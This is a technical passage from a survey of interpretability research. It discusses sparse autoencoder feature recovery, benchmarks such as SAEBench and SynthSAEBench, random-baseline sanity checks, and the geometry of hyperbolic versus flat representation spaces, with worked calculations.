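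The encoder's flat boundary is a likely reason for the difference. A latent that fires only within 30 degrees of its direction at strength 1 needs a threshold of 0.87. With that threshold, it fires within 64 degrees at strength 2 and never fires at strength 0.5, so the stretch of the curve it covers changes with strength. TopK may behave differently because scaling an activation (ignoring offsets) scales all the scores equally and leaves the same latents on top. Michaud and colleagues didn't test TopK.

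Nobody knows α for a real model. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B by how often they fired. Frequency fell with rank as a power law, with an exponent of −0.57 in one SAE and −0.74 in the other. From these exponents, they suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the size of the exponent is 1 + α, which would make α negative. Splitting and absorption also make latent frequencies a poor guide to feature frequencies.

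If an SAE crowds many latents onto one curve, neighbouring latents should have cosine similarities close to 1. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents whose cosine similarity with their nearest neighbour was above 0.97, but in the one they examined closely, those neighbours never fired. Close neighbours were more common in an SAE for the image model Inception-v1, but they could be duplicates. Michaud and colleagues therefore leave open whether real SAEs neglect rare features in favour of common curves.

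### Curved sets in flat space

All these curves lie in a flat space, where the network adds features and compares them by inner products. They change how many dimensions a concept uses. A circle fits seven weekdays into two dimensions, and Haiku's curve fits 150 counts mostly into six. With such features, superposition begins when the dimensions of all the subspaces add up to more than d.

Finding circles in activations is not evidence that the representation space is hyperbolic, or that it would work better if it were. A circle is curved only relative to the plane around it, and distances along it add up as they do on a straight line. Hyperbolic space is curved in its internal distances, which no flat space of the same dimension can reproduce.

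Distance along a curve matters when researchers change activations. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are 1.95 apart in a straight line and 2.69 apart along the circle. The midpoint of the straight line is only 0.22 from the centre, so it represents a day very weakly. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that moving activations in a straight line tends to push a model's predictions away from the intended ones, while following the curve keeps them much closer.

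The ordinary inner product can already encode distance along a curve. For two nearby points on a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, the inner product is about $1 - s^2/2$, where $s$ is the distance between them along the circle. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) develops this idea for more general features and reports support for it in text embeddings and language-model activations.

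Researchers can also define a curved distance over the whole activation space. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) treats two activations as far apart if they lead to very different output probabilities. A straight path is the shortest only under some definitions of distance. The researchers chose this distance to plan their interventions, and the model still adds vectors and takes inner products in flat space.

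## How can we tell whether the learned features are right?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can be equally sparse and reconstruct activations equally well, yet differ greatly in how many of the true features they find. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Each feature was a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and some features occurred far more often than others. Each activation combined about 20 features, and each SAE had 3,200 latents, with about 20 active per input. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, while the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

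Making all features equally frequent widened the gap between TopK and BatchTopK. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK still explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every input leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. Features are also crowded in this test. By the $\sqrt{k/d}$ rule, a linear readout has a typical error of 0.45, compared with 0.21 for 100 active features in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions. But crowding alone can't explain BatchTopK's failure, because TopK succeeded under the same conditions.

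### Comparing SAEs at a fixed budget

A fair comparison between SAE designs needs the same dictionary size m, active count k and training data and, ideally, the same amount of computation. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) met the first three conditions as far as the designs allowed. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and the active count ranged from 20 to about 1,000.

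Many test scores rise or fall with k, the number of active latents, so a design can look better simply because its SAE ended up with a higher k. This is hard to avoid when a penalty controls k only indirectly. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing whole curves of score against k, with k between 20 and 200. *SynthSAEBench* automatically adjusts the penalty during training until the SAE reaches the intended k.

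Computation is harder to equalise. In *SAEBench* every dictionary was trained on the same number of tokens, so the largest ones used about 16 times as much computation as the smallest, but each of the latents in the largest had fewer examples to learn from. With k = 40, an average latent in the smallest dictionary fires on 4.9 million of the 500 million tokens, compared with 305,000 in the largest. Some of the apparent effect of dictionary size could therefore come from differences in training. Most scores for the 16,000-latent SAEs had nearly levelled off by 50 million tokens, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that larger dictionaries may benefit from longer training.

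### Eight tests on language models

*SAEBench* contains the following tests.

| Test | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace the activations with their reconstructions and measure how well the model still predicts text |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a latent, then predict which passages activate it |
| Sparse probing | Predict a labelled property, such as a text's language, from one or a few latents |
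| Absorption | Measure how much of a "starts with S" direction comes from latents other than the main ones for S |
| Removing misleading cues | Delete the latents for gender from a classifier that should judge only profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Delete the latents for one class and check that classifiers for other classes still work |
| Separating related attributes (RAVEL) | Change latents so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French |
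| Unlearning | Suppress latents for hazardous biology and check that other knowledge survives |

Loss recovered compares three prediction losses, the model's normal loss H, its loss H* with reconstructed activations and its loss $H_0$ with the activations set to zero:

$$\frac{H_0 - H^*}{H_0 - H}$$

Suppose the loss is 2.5 with the original activations, 2.7 with the reconstructions and 12 with the layer set to zero. The score is 98%, although the reconstructions raise the loss by 8%. Setting a whole layer to zero raises the loss so much that mediocre reconstructions can score well. A perfect score also doesn't require interpretable latents. Principal component analysis reconstructs every activation exactly if it keeps all the components, but nearly all of them are active on every input.

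In automated interpretability, the judge sees 14 passages per latent, ten chosen at random and four chosen because they activate it. A judge that rejected every passage would be about 71% accurate. Random passages also make the task easy, because a description as broad as "legal text" may be enough to identify the passages that activate a latent for "plaintiff", even though it would fit many other latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend testing descriptions on passages that closely resemble the activating ones but lack the property, and checking whether a description also fits similar latents.

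Sparse probing can show that a latent predicts a property, but not that the model uses that property. The absorption test in *SAEBench* counts partial and shared absorption, which the measure in *A is for Absorption* missed, but it still has that measure's other limits.

Deleting a concept is a stricter test than steering with it, because deletion works only if the researchers have found all the latents that matter. Increasing one gender latent may change the model's answers even if ten other latents also represent gender. In the main results for the two deletion tests, the researchers could delete 20 latents.

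Steering results also depend on how researchers make the edit. If they replace the activation with an edited reconstruction, the measured effect includes the damage from imperfect reconstruction. To avoid this, they can add only the change in the latents to the original activation:

$$x' = x + \sum_j (z'_j - z_j)\, v_j$$

Even a clean, successful edit may not reveal how the model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with an activation of three numbers, adapting an argument by Makelov and colleagues. Later layers ignore the first number and add the other two. Input A gives (2, 0, 1), so the output is 1, and input B gives (0, 0, 0), so the output is 0. Copying A's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) into B changes B's activation to (1, 1, 0) and its output to 1, as if that direction carried the relevant information. But the outputs for A and B normally differ because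 of the third number, which the edit didn't change.

### Better reconstruction, worse features

Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with better reconstruction did not reliably do better on the other tests. With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction, and Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed less well than several other designs. Yet with 40 to 200 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs performed best on five of the eight tests, including sparse probing, absorption and the removal of misleading cues. The older ReLU design came last on loss recovered, but it was the best at single-latent probing with more than 200 active latents.

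Larger dictionaries improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every design. For most designs, they also worsened absorption and made misleading cues harder to remove. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting makes the cues harder to remove. Deleting 20 latents removes a smaller fraction of a larger dictionary, but the decline persisted when they deleted more. Matryoshka SAEs mostly avoided the problem, as their nested design would suggest.

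No single number of active latents (k) was best on every test. Results on targeted probe perturbation and RAVEL were best with more than 400, while automated interpretability results were often best with few. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise and advise against combining the tests into one score.

Some of these rankings may not hold for other models. The Matryoshka advantage in removing misleading cues disappeared in Pythia-160M, possibly because such a small model represents professions and gender poorly. *SynthSAEBench* reports that several *SAEBench* scores are too noisy to distinguish similar designs unless researchers train many copies of each. The largest differences, such as the 30 to 40% margins for hierarchical designs on absorption and misleading cues, are less likely to be noise.

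### Activations with known features

*SynthSAEBench* avoids the missing answer key by generating activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions. For each activation, the generator goes through four steps:

1. It draws a random number for each feature, with weak correlations between them, and switches on the features whose numbers exceed their thresholds. The thresholds give the features frequencies between 40% and 0.05%.
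2. It switches off any feature whose parent is off. The hierarchy consists of 128 trees with 10,880 features in total. Each parent has four children, and at most one of them can be active.
3. It gives each active feature a strength, which for a child rises with the parent's strength.
4. It adds up the directions in these proportions, plus a constant offset. About 34 features are active on an average input.

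The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents. The benchmark compares each latent's direction with the known feature directions and uses F1 to score how well the latent detects its closest feature. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 score, about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor directions and poor detection. Raising k made latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but fire more often when the features were absent. Researchers had already seen all these patterns in SAEs for language models, which is some evidence that the artificial data are realistic enough to be useful.

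Supervised probes scored 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so a linear readout could recover nearly all the information. The probes had labels for every feature and a separately tuned threshold for each, while the SAEs had neither. The gap of about 0.09 therefore includes the effect of working without labels as well as any faults in the SAEs.

In tests with known features, reducing the number of dimensions made the features overlap more, and most designs then explained less of the variance. Matching pursuit explained more, even though its directions moved further from the true ones. Tests on language models could not have shown this, because their true features are unknown. Choosing latents one at a time, as matching pursuit does, is a good way to decode with the right dictionary, but when features overlap more it also lets a wrong dictionary fit the data well.

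The benchmark's creators argue that a design that fails on ideal linear features is unlikely to work on a real model. That is reasonable when the dictionary is too small, as it usually is. But the benchmark has only one latent for every four features, so feature hedging is expected, and the results don't show how these designs would perform with enough latents. Korznikov and colleagues provided enough latents, and three of their four designs still failed, though in a much more crowded space.

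Rankings from artificial data can also change with the settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment with 128 features in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them at k = 20 but only 23.4% at k = 50. For a language model, nobody knows the right number of features, their correlations or the depth of their hierarchy. *SynthSAEBench* also contains no curves such as the weekday circle, so it doesn't test how a design handles them.

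### SAEs with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests can distinguish a trained SAE from one that is partly random. They used three baselines. The first fixes the dictionary directions at random values and trains the rest of the SAE. The second fixes the encoder directions and trains the thresholds and the dictionary. The third, which they call soft-frozen, lets each dictionary direction move as long as its cosine with its random starting point stays at 0.8 or above.

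They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on the same 500 million tokens, mainly with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Their headline scores are close:

| Test | Trained SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baselines are only partly random. With a fixed dictionary, training still determines when each latent fires. A soft-frozen direction can turn by 37 degrees, enough to give it a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting point. In 2,304 dimensions, that is nearly 30 times the typical cosine between random directions. RAVEL also trains a selector on 7,000 examples to choose which latents to change, and a good selector may find a useful combination in a mediocre dictionary.

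The results show that an SAE can score about 0.9 on interpretability while its directions remain far from the ones unrestricted training would find, so such a score is poor evidence for any particular set of features. They don't show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing. Korznikov and colleagues also noticed that the directions in ordinary SAEs tend to stay near their random starting points while the loss levels off early. If that is common, the soft-frozen baseline may resemble ordinary training more closely than intended.

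A related test randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues, who trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and in several settings got aggregate scores similar to those for trained transformers. This can happen because a random transformer still receives real text and gives different words different vectors. A latent that fires on one word can therefore be easy to describe even though the model has learned nothing about the word.

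Similar scores also don't mean the dictionaries are the same, as Borobia and colleagues' comparison of overlaps showed. A random copy is still a useful control. If the copy matches a score used to support a claim about learned computation, the claim needs other evidence.

### Agreement between training runs

SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings can learn different dictionaries if they start from different random weights. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies that found SAEs highly sensitive to initialisation and training settings. If two runs describe the same activations with different latents, neither set of latents can be the complete and unique list of the model's features.

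Both lists may still be correct but incomplete. Suppose a model has 10,000 equally useful features and each SAE has room for 5,000. If each run finds a random half, only about half of the latents in one dictionary will have a match in the other, even though every latent is right. Disagreement is more worrying when the dictionary is large enough for all the features, but nobody knows how large that is for a language model.

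Latents that agree across runs can still be wrong, because absorption and hedging lower the training loss and so can produce the same wrong latents in every run. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore say that recurrence is not enough evidence of a latent's meaning. They propose matching latents across runs and then testing whether editing the matched latents has the same effect on the model.

### Simpler methods as competitors

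If SAE latents were the model's own variables, they should be good inputs for a classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 9B and again on Llama 3.1 8B. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, SAE probes that combined latents from many tokens seemed to have an advantage, but it shrank once ordinary probes could also combine activations across tokens. Gallifant and colleagues reported better results for SAE classifiers, but their baseline used only the last token, which may explain part of the disagreement. The cause remains uncertain because the two studies also differed in their models, data and feature selection.

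Steering shows a larger gap in at least one case. On CLaS-Bench, a test of making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language, researchers obtained steering directions by subtracting the average activation for other text from the average for the target language. This method scored 84.5 when applied directly to activations, while a version based on SAE latents scored 42.3. The two versions used different layers, partly because SAEs were available for only some layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. *SAEBench* reports a similar result on RAVEL, where a supervised method that learns its own directions reached 0.87.

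Defenders of SAEs reply that these contests suit supervised methods because the researchers know which concept they want. An SAE offers a list of candidates before anyone has chosen a concept or collected labels. Lamsiyah and colleagues broadly accept this and recommend a supervised probe for a known target and an SAE for exploration or for comparisons across many questions. The reply is reasonable, but it supports only the weaker claim that SAEs are useful. A list can be useful for exploration even if many of its entries are blends, so its usefulness is weak evidence that the model computes with those entries.

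### The right direction without an effect

A latent can point in exactly the right direction but never fire when its feature is present. Researchers usually compare features with dictionary directions, but the encoder determines when a latent fires. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested both the dictionary and the encoder on an eight-dimensional toy network that had stored 22 of 32 features. For each stored feature, Bal found the latent whose direction had the largest absolute cosine with the feature's direction, presented the feature alone and checked whether the latent fired. Bal then deleted the latent or forced it on and measured how the network's output changed.

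The audit covered two TopK SAEs with 128 latents each, a good one with k = 4 and a deliberately degraded one with k = 13. In the first runs, the matched latent never fired for 2 of the 22 features in the good SAE and for 17 of the 22 in the degraded one. The paper's abstract describes the second figure as 77% of features that passed a cosine threshold of 0.90. But the 22 features include all matched pairs, whether or not they passed the threshold, and the text identifies only one of the 17 as above it.

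A later, fully repeatable run gives more modest figures. In the good SAE, all 22 features passed the threshold, and 2 of their latents (9%) never fired. In the degraded SAE, 18 features passed, compared with only about 2 in the earlier runs, and 3 of the 18 latents (17%) never fired. Bal attributes the changed counts to small numerical differences that made training end at different weights. The change is so large that neither set of figures for the degraded SAE is a reliable estimate.

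It is clearer why these failures happen than how often they do. The network had stored some features as antipodal pairs, and one latent matched both members of a pair, with cosines near 1 and −1. Latent activations can't be negative, so the latent fired for one feature and never for the other. Both still counted as recovered because the score used the absolute value of the cosine. Five such pairs account for every inactive match in the repeatable run.

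A signed cosine would have rejected these matches. The audit also examined only the closest latent for each feature, so another latent with a slightly lower cosine might have fired for the second member of the pair. An inactive best match therefore doesn't prove that the SAE lacks a working latent for the feature.

The same latents could still steer the network. Forcing one of them to a negative value raised the output for the second feature 310 times as much as it changed the others on average, although deleting the latent had no effect. A latent may therefore be effective for changing a feature even if it is useless for monitoring it, so each use needs its own test. Cosine was also a weaker guide in the degraded SAE, where it was needed most. Its correlation with the logarithm of how selectively deletion affected the target was 0.47 there, compared with 0.86 in the good SAE.

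Bal then applied the method to a published SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. Only seven concepts had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those seven latents never fired. Seven latents are far too few to estimate how often this happens. Another latent was the closest match for eight unrelated concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. This could mean that the latent mixes many features, or that directions estimated from so few prompts share a component unrelated to the concepts.

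### Near-orthogonality as a test

Researchers can also check an SAE's geometry without labels or interventions. Top-AFA, a design that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses the assumption that features are nearly orthogonal to choose how many latents should be active on each input. Leaving out the offset, the squared length of a reconstruction is

$$\lVert \hat{x} \rVert^2 = \sum_j z_j^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} z_i z_j\, (v_i \cdot v_j)$$

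If the active directions are nearly perpendicular, the second sum is small, so the squared activations of the latents should add up to roughly the squared length of the original activation. A much smaller total suggests that too little is active, and a much larger one suggests too much. Lamsiyah and colleagues report bounds on the error of this approximation and experiments with the method on GPT-2.

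Costa and Tolooshams's measurements of interactions between active latents showed that the second sum isn't always small. A mismatch in the totals may therefore come from real overlap rather than a wrong active count.

A match is also weak evidence, because any set of d perpendicular axes passes the test exactly, by Pythagoras's theorem, whatever the axes represent. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so we can't use low overlap to tell a learned dictionary from the fixed random one in Korznikov and colleagues' first baseline.

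The check can't detect absorption either. Suppose "starts with S" and the rest of what defines "short" are perpendicular features, each with strength 1, so the activation has a squared length of 2. Two correct latents each fire with strength 1, and their squared strengths add up to 2. After full absorption, a single latent with a unit-length direction fires with strength √2, so its squared strength is also 2.

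## Does hyperbolic space have more room?

Hyperbolic space has far more room for separate points than flat space of the same dimension, but no more room for directions. The extra room makes trees much easier to represent in only two or three dimensions. It doesn't help a network add several features together and read them back, which superposition requires.

### Negative curvature

Curvature determines how quickly circles grow with their radius. In a flat plane, a circle of radius r has a circumference of 2πr. In the hyperbolic plane, the circumference is 2π sinh r, where sinh r is $(e^r - e^{-r})/2$. The two are nearly equal for small circles, but at radius 10 the circumference is about 63 in the flat plane and about 69,000 in the hyperbolic plane.

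The volume of a ball of radius r in d dimensions grows in proportion to $r^d$ in flat space and roughly to $e^{(d-1)r}$ in hyperbolic space with a curvature of −1. *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general curvature as $-1/R^2$, where R sets the scale of the space. Over distances much shorter than R, the space is almost flat, so a network that keeps its activations that close together gets hardly any extra room.

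Computers need coordinates for hyperbolic points, and two systems are common. The Poincaré ball fits the whole of hyperbolic space inside a ball of radius 1. Mishne, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *The Numerical Stability of Hyperbolic Representation Learning*, give the distance between two points x and y as

$$D = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert x - y \rVert^2}{(1 - \lVert x \rVert^2)(1 - \lVert y \rVert^2)}\right)$$

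where arcosh is the inverse of cosh r, or $(e^r + e^{-r})/2$. As a point approaches the edge of the ball, the denominator shrinks towards zero and distances grow without limit. A point at hyperbolic distance 10 from the centre lies at 0.99991 in the ball.

The Lorentz model uses d + 1 coordinates, numbered from 0. A point at distance r from the centre, in the direction of a unit vector u, has the coordinates (cosh r, u sinh r). The distance between two points is

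$$D = \operatorname{arcosh}(x_0 y_0 - x_1 y_1 - \dots - x_d y_d)$$

Suppose two points lie at radius 10 and their directions differ by 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees. In flat space they are 0.1 apart. In hyperbolic space, the expression in brackets is $\cosh^2 10 - \sinh^2 10 \cos 0.01$, or about 6,065, so the distance is 9.4. The shortest path between the points goes in to about 6 from the centre and back out, much as the route between two leaves of a tree goes through a shared branch. A hyperbolic circle of radius 10 fits 628 points at least 9.4 apart, while a flat circle of the same radius fits six.

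### Room for trees

The hyperbolic plane can represent any finite tree almost perfectly, a result that Mishne and colleagues attribute to a 2011 paper by Sarkar. The distortion of such a representation is the factor by which it stretches some distances relative to others, so a distortion of 1 means that all proportions are correct.

A single fork shows why a tree fits better in hyperbolic space than in flat space. Suppose three edges of length s meet at a vertex, 120 degrees apart. In the tree, the far ends of two edges are 2s apart, because the only route between them passes through the vertex. In a flat plane they are 1.73s apart, which is 13% too short at every scale. In the hyperbolic plane they are about 2s − 0.29 apart once s is larger than 2. The shortfall stays near 0.29 as the edges get longer, so it becomes negligible relative to the total distance.

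Repeating the fork at every vertex gives a binary tree, in which each branch splits in two. The distortion is about 1.1 with edges of length 3.4, however deep the tree is, and falls to about 1.01 with edges of length 29.

Another measure of room is the kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. It is six for discs of any size in a flat plane, but in the hyperbolic plane it grows with the radius. The formulas in *Kissing Number in Hyperbolic Space* (Dostert and Kolpakov, 2019) give 9 for discs of radius 1 and 466 for discs of radius 5. In n-dimensional hyperbolic space, the kissing number for balls of radius $r$ grows in proportion to $e^{(n-1)r}$. On a sphere, which has positive curvature, it falls as the radius grows (Dostert and Kolpakov, 2020, *Kissing Number in Non-Euclidean Spaces of Constant Sectional Curvature*).

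### Points and directions

Hyperbolic space has no more directions at a point than flat space of the same dimension. At any point x, the Poincaré ball multiplies short lengths in every direction by the same factor, $2/(1 - \lVert x \rVert^2)$. This factor cancels when we calculate a cosine, so angles are the same as in flat space. The limits on perpendicular and near-orthogonal directions are therefore the same too. For example, at least 28,000 directions still fit into 4,096 dimensions at a cosine limit of 0.1.

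Kissing numbers grow because the directions to the neighbours can be almost parallel. Dostert and Kolpakov prove that counting the balls is equivalent to counting directions on an ordinary sphere, provided that no two directions have a cosine above

$$1 - \frac{1}{1 + \cosh 2r}$$

For very small balls, this limit is a cosine of 0.5, or 60 degrees. For balls of radius 5, it is 0.9999, or 0.77 degrees. So the 466 neighbours fit because points in nearly identical directions can be far apart in hyperbolic space, but a linear readout needs cosines close to zero to keep interference low.

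Separating nearly identical directions is useful when each point stands for one thing, such as a word in a taxonomy. But an activation in superposition must represent perhaps 50 features at once. Each combination could have its own point, but a million features have about $10^{235}$ combinations of 50. The network would then have to find the right point for each combination and recover the features from it. In flat space, addition and linear probes are a simple way to do both.

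### Adding features

The usual replacement for addition in the Poincaré ball is Möbius addition. Patil and colleagues define it, for a curvature of −1, as

$$x \oplus y = \frac{(1 + 2\,x \cdot y + \lVert y \rVert^2)\,x + (1 - \lVert x \rVert^2)\,y}{1 + 2\,x \cdot y + \lVert x \rVert^2 \lVert y \rVert^2}$$

Möbius addition is neither commutative nor associative. Its formula treats x and y differently, so the order matters. If x is (0.5, 0) and y is (0, 0.5), then x ⊕ y is (0.59, 0.35) but y ⊕ x is (0.35, 0.59). With the same x and y, (x ⊕ y) ⊕ (−x) is (0.24, 0.44) but x ⊕ (y ⊕ (−x)) is (0.38, 0.58), so the grouping matters too.

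The linear representation hypothesis relies on both properties. In flat space, an activation depends only on which features are present and how strongly, and each feature shifts a linear reading by a fixed amount, whatever else is active. With Möbius addition, the same features can produce different activations, and each feature's effect depends on the others.

The effect is severe near the edge of the ball. Suppose x now lies on the first axis at radius 10, and y is still (0, 0.5). A probe that reads the second coordinate should return 0.5, but it returns 0.00007 for x ⊕ y and 0.80 for y ⊕ x. In the first case, the strong feature x almost erases the perpendicular feature y from the reading.

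A network could always add its features in the same order, but decoding would still be harder. Möbius addition satisfies (−x) ⊕ (x ⊕ y) = y, so a decoder that has detected x can remove it by adding −x on the left. Adding −y on the right doesn't generally recover x. A decoder that subtracts one detected feature at a time would therefore have to remove features in the right order, even though it starts without a list of which features are present.

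Patil and colleagues describe a workaround in which a network uses a logarithmic map to move hyperbolic points into the tangent space at the centre, which is a flat space of d dimensions. The network adds the points there and uses an exponential map to return the result to the ball. This addition is commutative and associative, and linear probes work. But the features now share a flat space with the same number of dimensions as the ball, so k active features with random directions still cause a typical reading error of $\sqrt{k/d}$.

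### Reading features with hyperbolic boundaries

Hyperbolic space has its own equivalent of a linear readout, which doesn't require the tangent space. A flat linear probe with a threshold reports a feature as present when the activation lies beyond a flat boundary. Mishne and colleagues give the formula for a hyperbolic boundary that lies at distance a from the centre and is perpendicular to a unit direction z. In Lorentz coordinates it consists of the points for which

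$$\cosh(a)\,(z \cdot x_r) = \sinh(a)\,x_0$$

where $x_r$ is the list of coordinates after $x_0$. Dividing both sides by $x_0 \cosh a$ gives

$$z \cdot \frac{x_r}{x_0} = \tanh a$$

This is an ordinary linear threshold applied to the vector $x_r/x_0$, which has d coordinates and a length below 1. Every hyperbolic readout of this kind is therefore equivalent to a flat readout in the same number of dimensions, so flat boundaries can correctly read out any collection of feature combinations that hyperbolic boundaries can. The two geometries differ only in how far the points lie from the boundaries, and so in the safety margin.

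The formula also shows why reading many features at once uses so little of the extra room. Suppose 50 features have perpendicular directions and boundaries at the same distance a, and all 50 are present. Then 50 coordinates of $x_r/x_0$ must each exceed tanh a. Their squares sum to less than 1, so tanh a must be below $1/\sqrt{50}$, which puts the boundaries within 0.14 of the centre. At that radius, the circumference of a hyperbolic circle is only 0.3% larger than that of a flat one.

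Boundaries further from the origin are good at isolating single points but cannot be used to detect several features together. If two boundaries lie at distance 5, no activation can be beyond both unless their directions are within about 1.5 degrees of each other. In flat space, an activation can be beyond both unless their directions are exactly opposite, because activations can be as long as necessary.

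### The cost in precision

Most of the extra room lies near the edge of the Poincaré ball, where rounding errors distort distances most. Standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds $1 - 5 \times 10^{-17}$ to 1. Mishne and colleagues calculate that the Poincaré ball can therefore represent points correctly only up to a hyperbolic distance of about 38 from the centre. Points further out may be rounded to the edge, which is infinitely far from every point inside the ball.

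The Lorentz model reaches its limit sooner, at a radius of about 19. There $x_0$ is about $10^8$ and its square about $10^{16}$, so subtracting 1 from the square has no effect, and the computer can no longer check that the coordinates describe a point in hyperbolic space. Mishne and colleagues consider this a softer limit, because the other coordinates remain usable. For 32-bit numbers, the same calculations give limits of about 17 and 9, so two points at radius 10 are already beyond the Lorentz limit.

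Training can use even less of the Poincaré ball. When a point is $10^{-k}$ from the edge, a training step of ordinary size moves its coordinates by only about $10^{-2k}$. At radius 19, k is 8, so the step is about $10^{-16}$ and rounding removes it. A much larger learning rate would compensate, but Mishne and colleagues warn that it would make training unstable. Updates in the Lorentz model don't vanish so quickly.

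Mishne and colleagues tested this by training embeddings of small artificial trees in the hyperbolic plane. In the table, the worst-case distortion compares the most stretched distance with the most compressed one, and the diameter is the largest distance between any two points.

| Coordinates | Worst-case distortion, first tree | Worst-case distortion, second tree | Diameter, first tree |
|---|---|---|---|
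| Poincaré ball | 4.1 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| Lorentz model | 2.5 | 3.3 | 10.2 |
| Flat vectors mapped into hyperbolic space | 2.3 | 2.7 | 10.9 |

The Poincaré embeddings stayed small, which fits the prediction that points get stuck as they move outwards. Sarkar's theorem allows distortion close to 1, and even the best results were far from that, though average distortion was below 1.07 in every case.

The method in the last row stores each point as a Euclidean vector and maps it into hyperbolic space when computing the loss requires a distance. This removes the limit on storage, but Mishne and colleagues note that calculating distances can still cause numerical problems.

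Mishne and colleagues also cite a 2018 result by Sala and colleagues on the precision that a tree needs. For a distortion of 1 + ε in the Poincaré ball, the number of bits must be at least of the order of

$$\frac{\ell \log q}{\varepsilon}$$

where ℓ is the longest distance in the tree, in edges, and q is the largest number of edges at any vertex. The fork explains the dependence on ε. Halving the error requires edges twice as long, which puts the leaves twice as far out, and each extra unit of radius takes another 1.4 bits. Kaushik, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Representations via Hyperbolic Geometry*, claim that on the order of log(1/ε) bits are enough for any finite tree. The two claims are incompatible, because the lower bound grows much faster as ε shrinks, and also grows with the depth of the tree.

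A binary tree with 20 levels has about two million vertices. At a distortion of 1.1, its leaves lie at a radius of about 63, well beyond the 64-bit limit. Shortening the edges to 2.1 brings the leaves just within a radius of 38 but raises the distortion to about 1.2. This construction fails within the Lorentz limit of 19, because the edges are so short that neighbouring branches run into each other.

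No choice of coordinates can remove this limit completely, because a list of $d$ 64-bit numbers has at most $2^{64d}$ possible values. Hyperbolic geometry can spread those values further apart without increasing their number.

### How bad is flat space at trees?

Flat space cannot represent large trees perfectly, but with enough dimensions the distortion grows extremely slowly. Jean Bourgain proved in 1986 that a complete binary tree of depth ℓ has a distortion of order $\sqrt{\log \ell}$ in flat space, however many dimensions are available. Lee, Naor and Peres (2007), in *Trees and Markov convexity*, also credit Jiří Matoušek with the matching upper bound. Any tree with n points fits into flat space with a distortion of at most the order of

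$$\sqrt{\log \log n}$$

The two results agree because the depth of a binary tree is about log n.

Kloeckner's *Yet another short proof of Bourgain's distorsion estimate* (2013) shows where the distortion comes from. If an embedding stretches the distances from a vertex to two grandchildren by the same child almost as much as possible, both grandchildren must lie near the same point on the line from the vertex through the child, which puts them too close to each other. So at least one grandchild must fall short of the maximum distance from the vertex. Keeping only such grandchildren leaves a binary tree of half the depth, with slightly less distortion. For a tree of depth $\ell$, repeating this until one level remains takes $\log_2 \ell$ rounds. Each round lowers a distortion of $D$ by at least a constant divided by $D$, and distortion cannot fall below 1, so the initial $D^2$ must be at least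 of order $\log_2 \ell$.

Kloeckner also works out the constant. For large depths, the distortion is at least

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\log_2 \ell}$$

plus smaller terms. This leading term exceeds 1 only for trees more than 256 levels deep, which have more than $10^{77}$ vertices. Small trees still have some distortion. A vertex with three neighbours has a distortion of at least 1.15 in any number of flat dimensions. But the growth that Bourgain discovered has little effect on trees of realistic size.

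An explicit embedding confirms this. It gives every edge of the tree its own axis. A vertex has coordinates 1, √2, √3 and so on for the edges along its route up to the root, and zero for all other edges. For two leaves on opposite sides of a tree with 20 levels, the squared coordinates add up to 2(1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420. The leaves are therefore 20.5 apart instead of 40, a ratio of 0.51, which is the largest compression in this embedding. The largest stretch is between neighbouring vertices near the bottom of the tree, which are 1.32 apart instead of 1. The distortion is 1.32/0.51, or about 2.6.

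This embedding uses two million axes, but the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma allows far fewer. For the tree with 20 levels, a random projection into 4,096 dimensions would raise the distortion from 2.6 to about 3.

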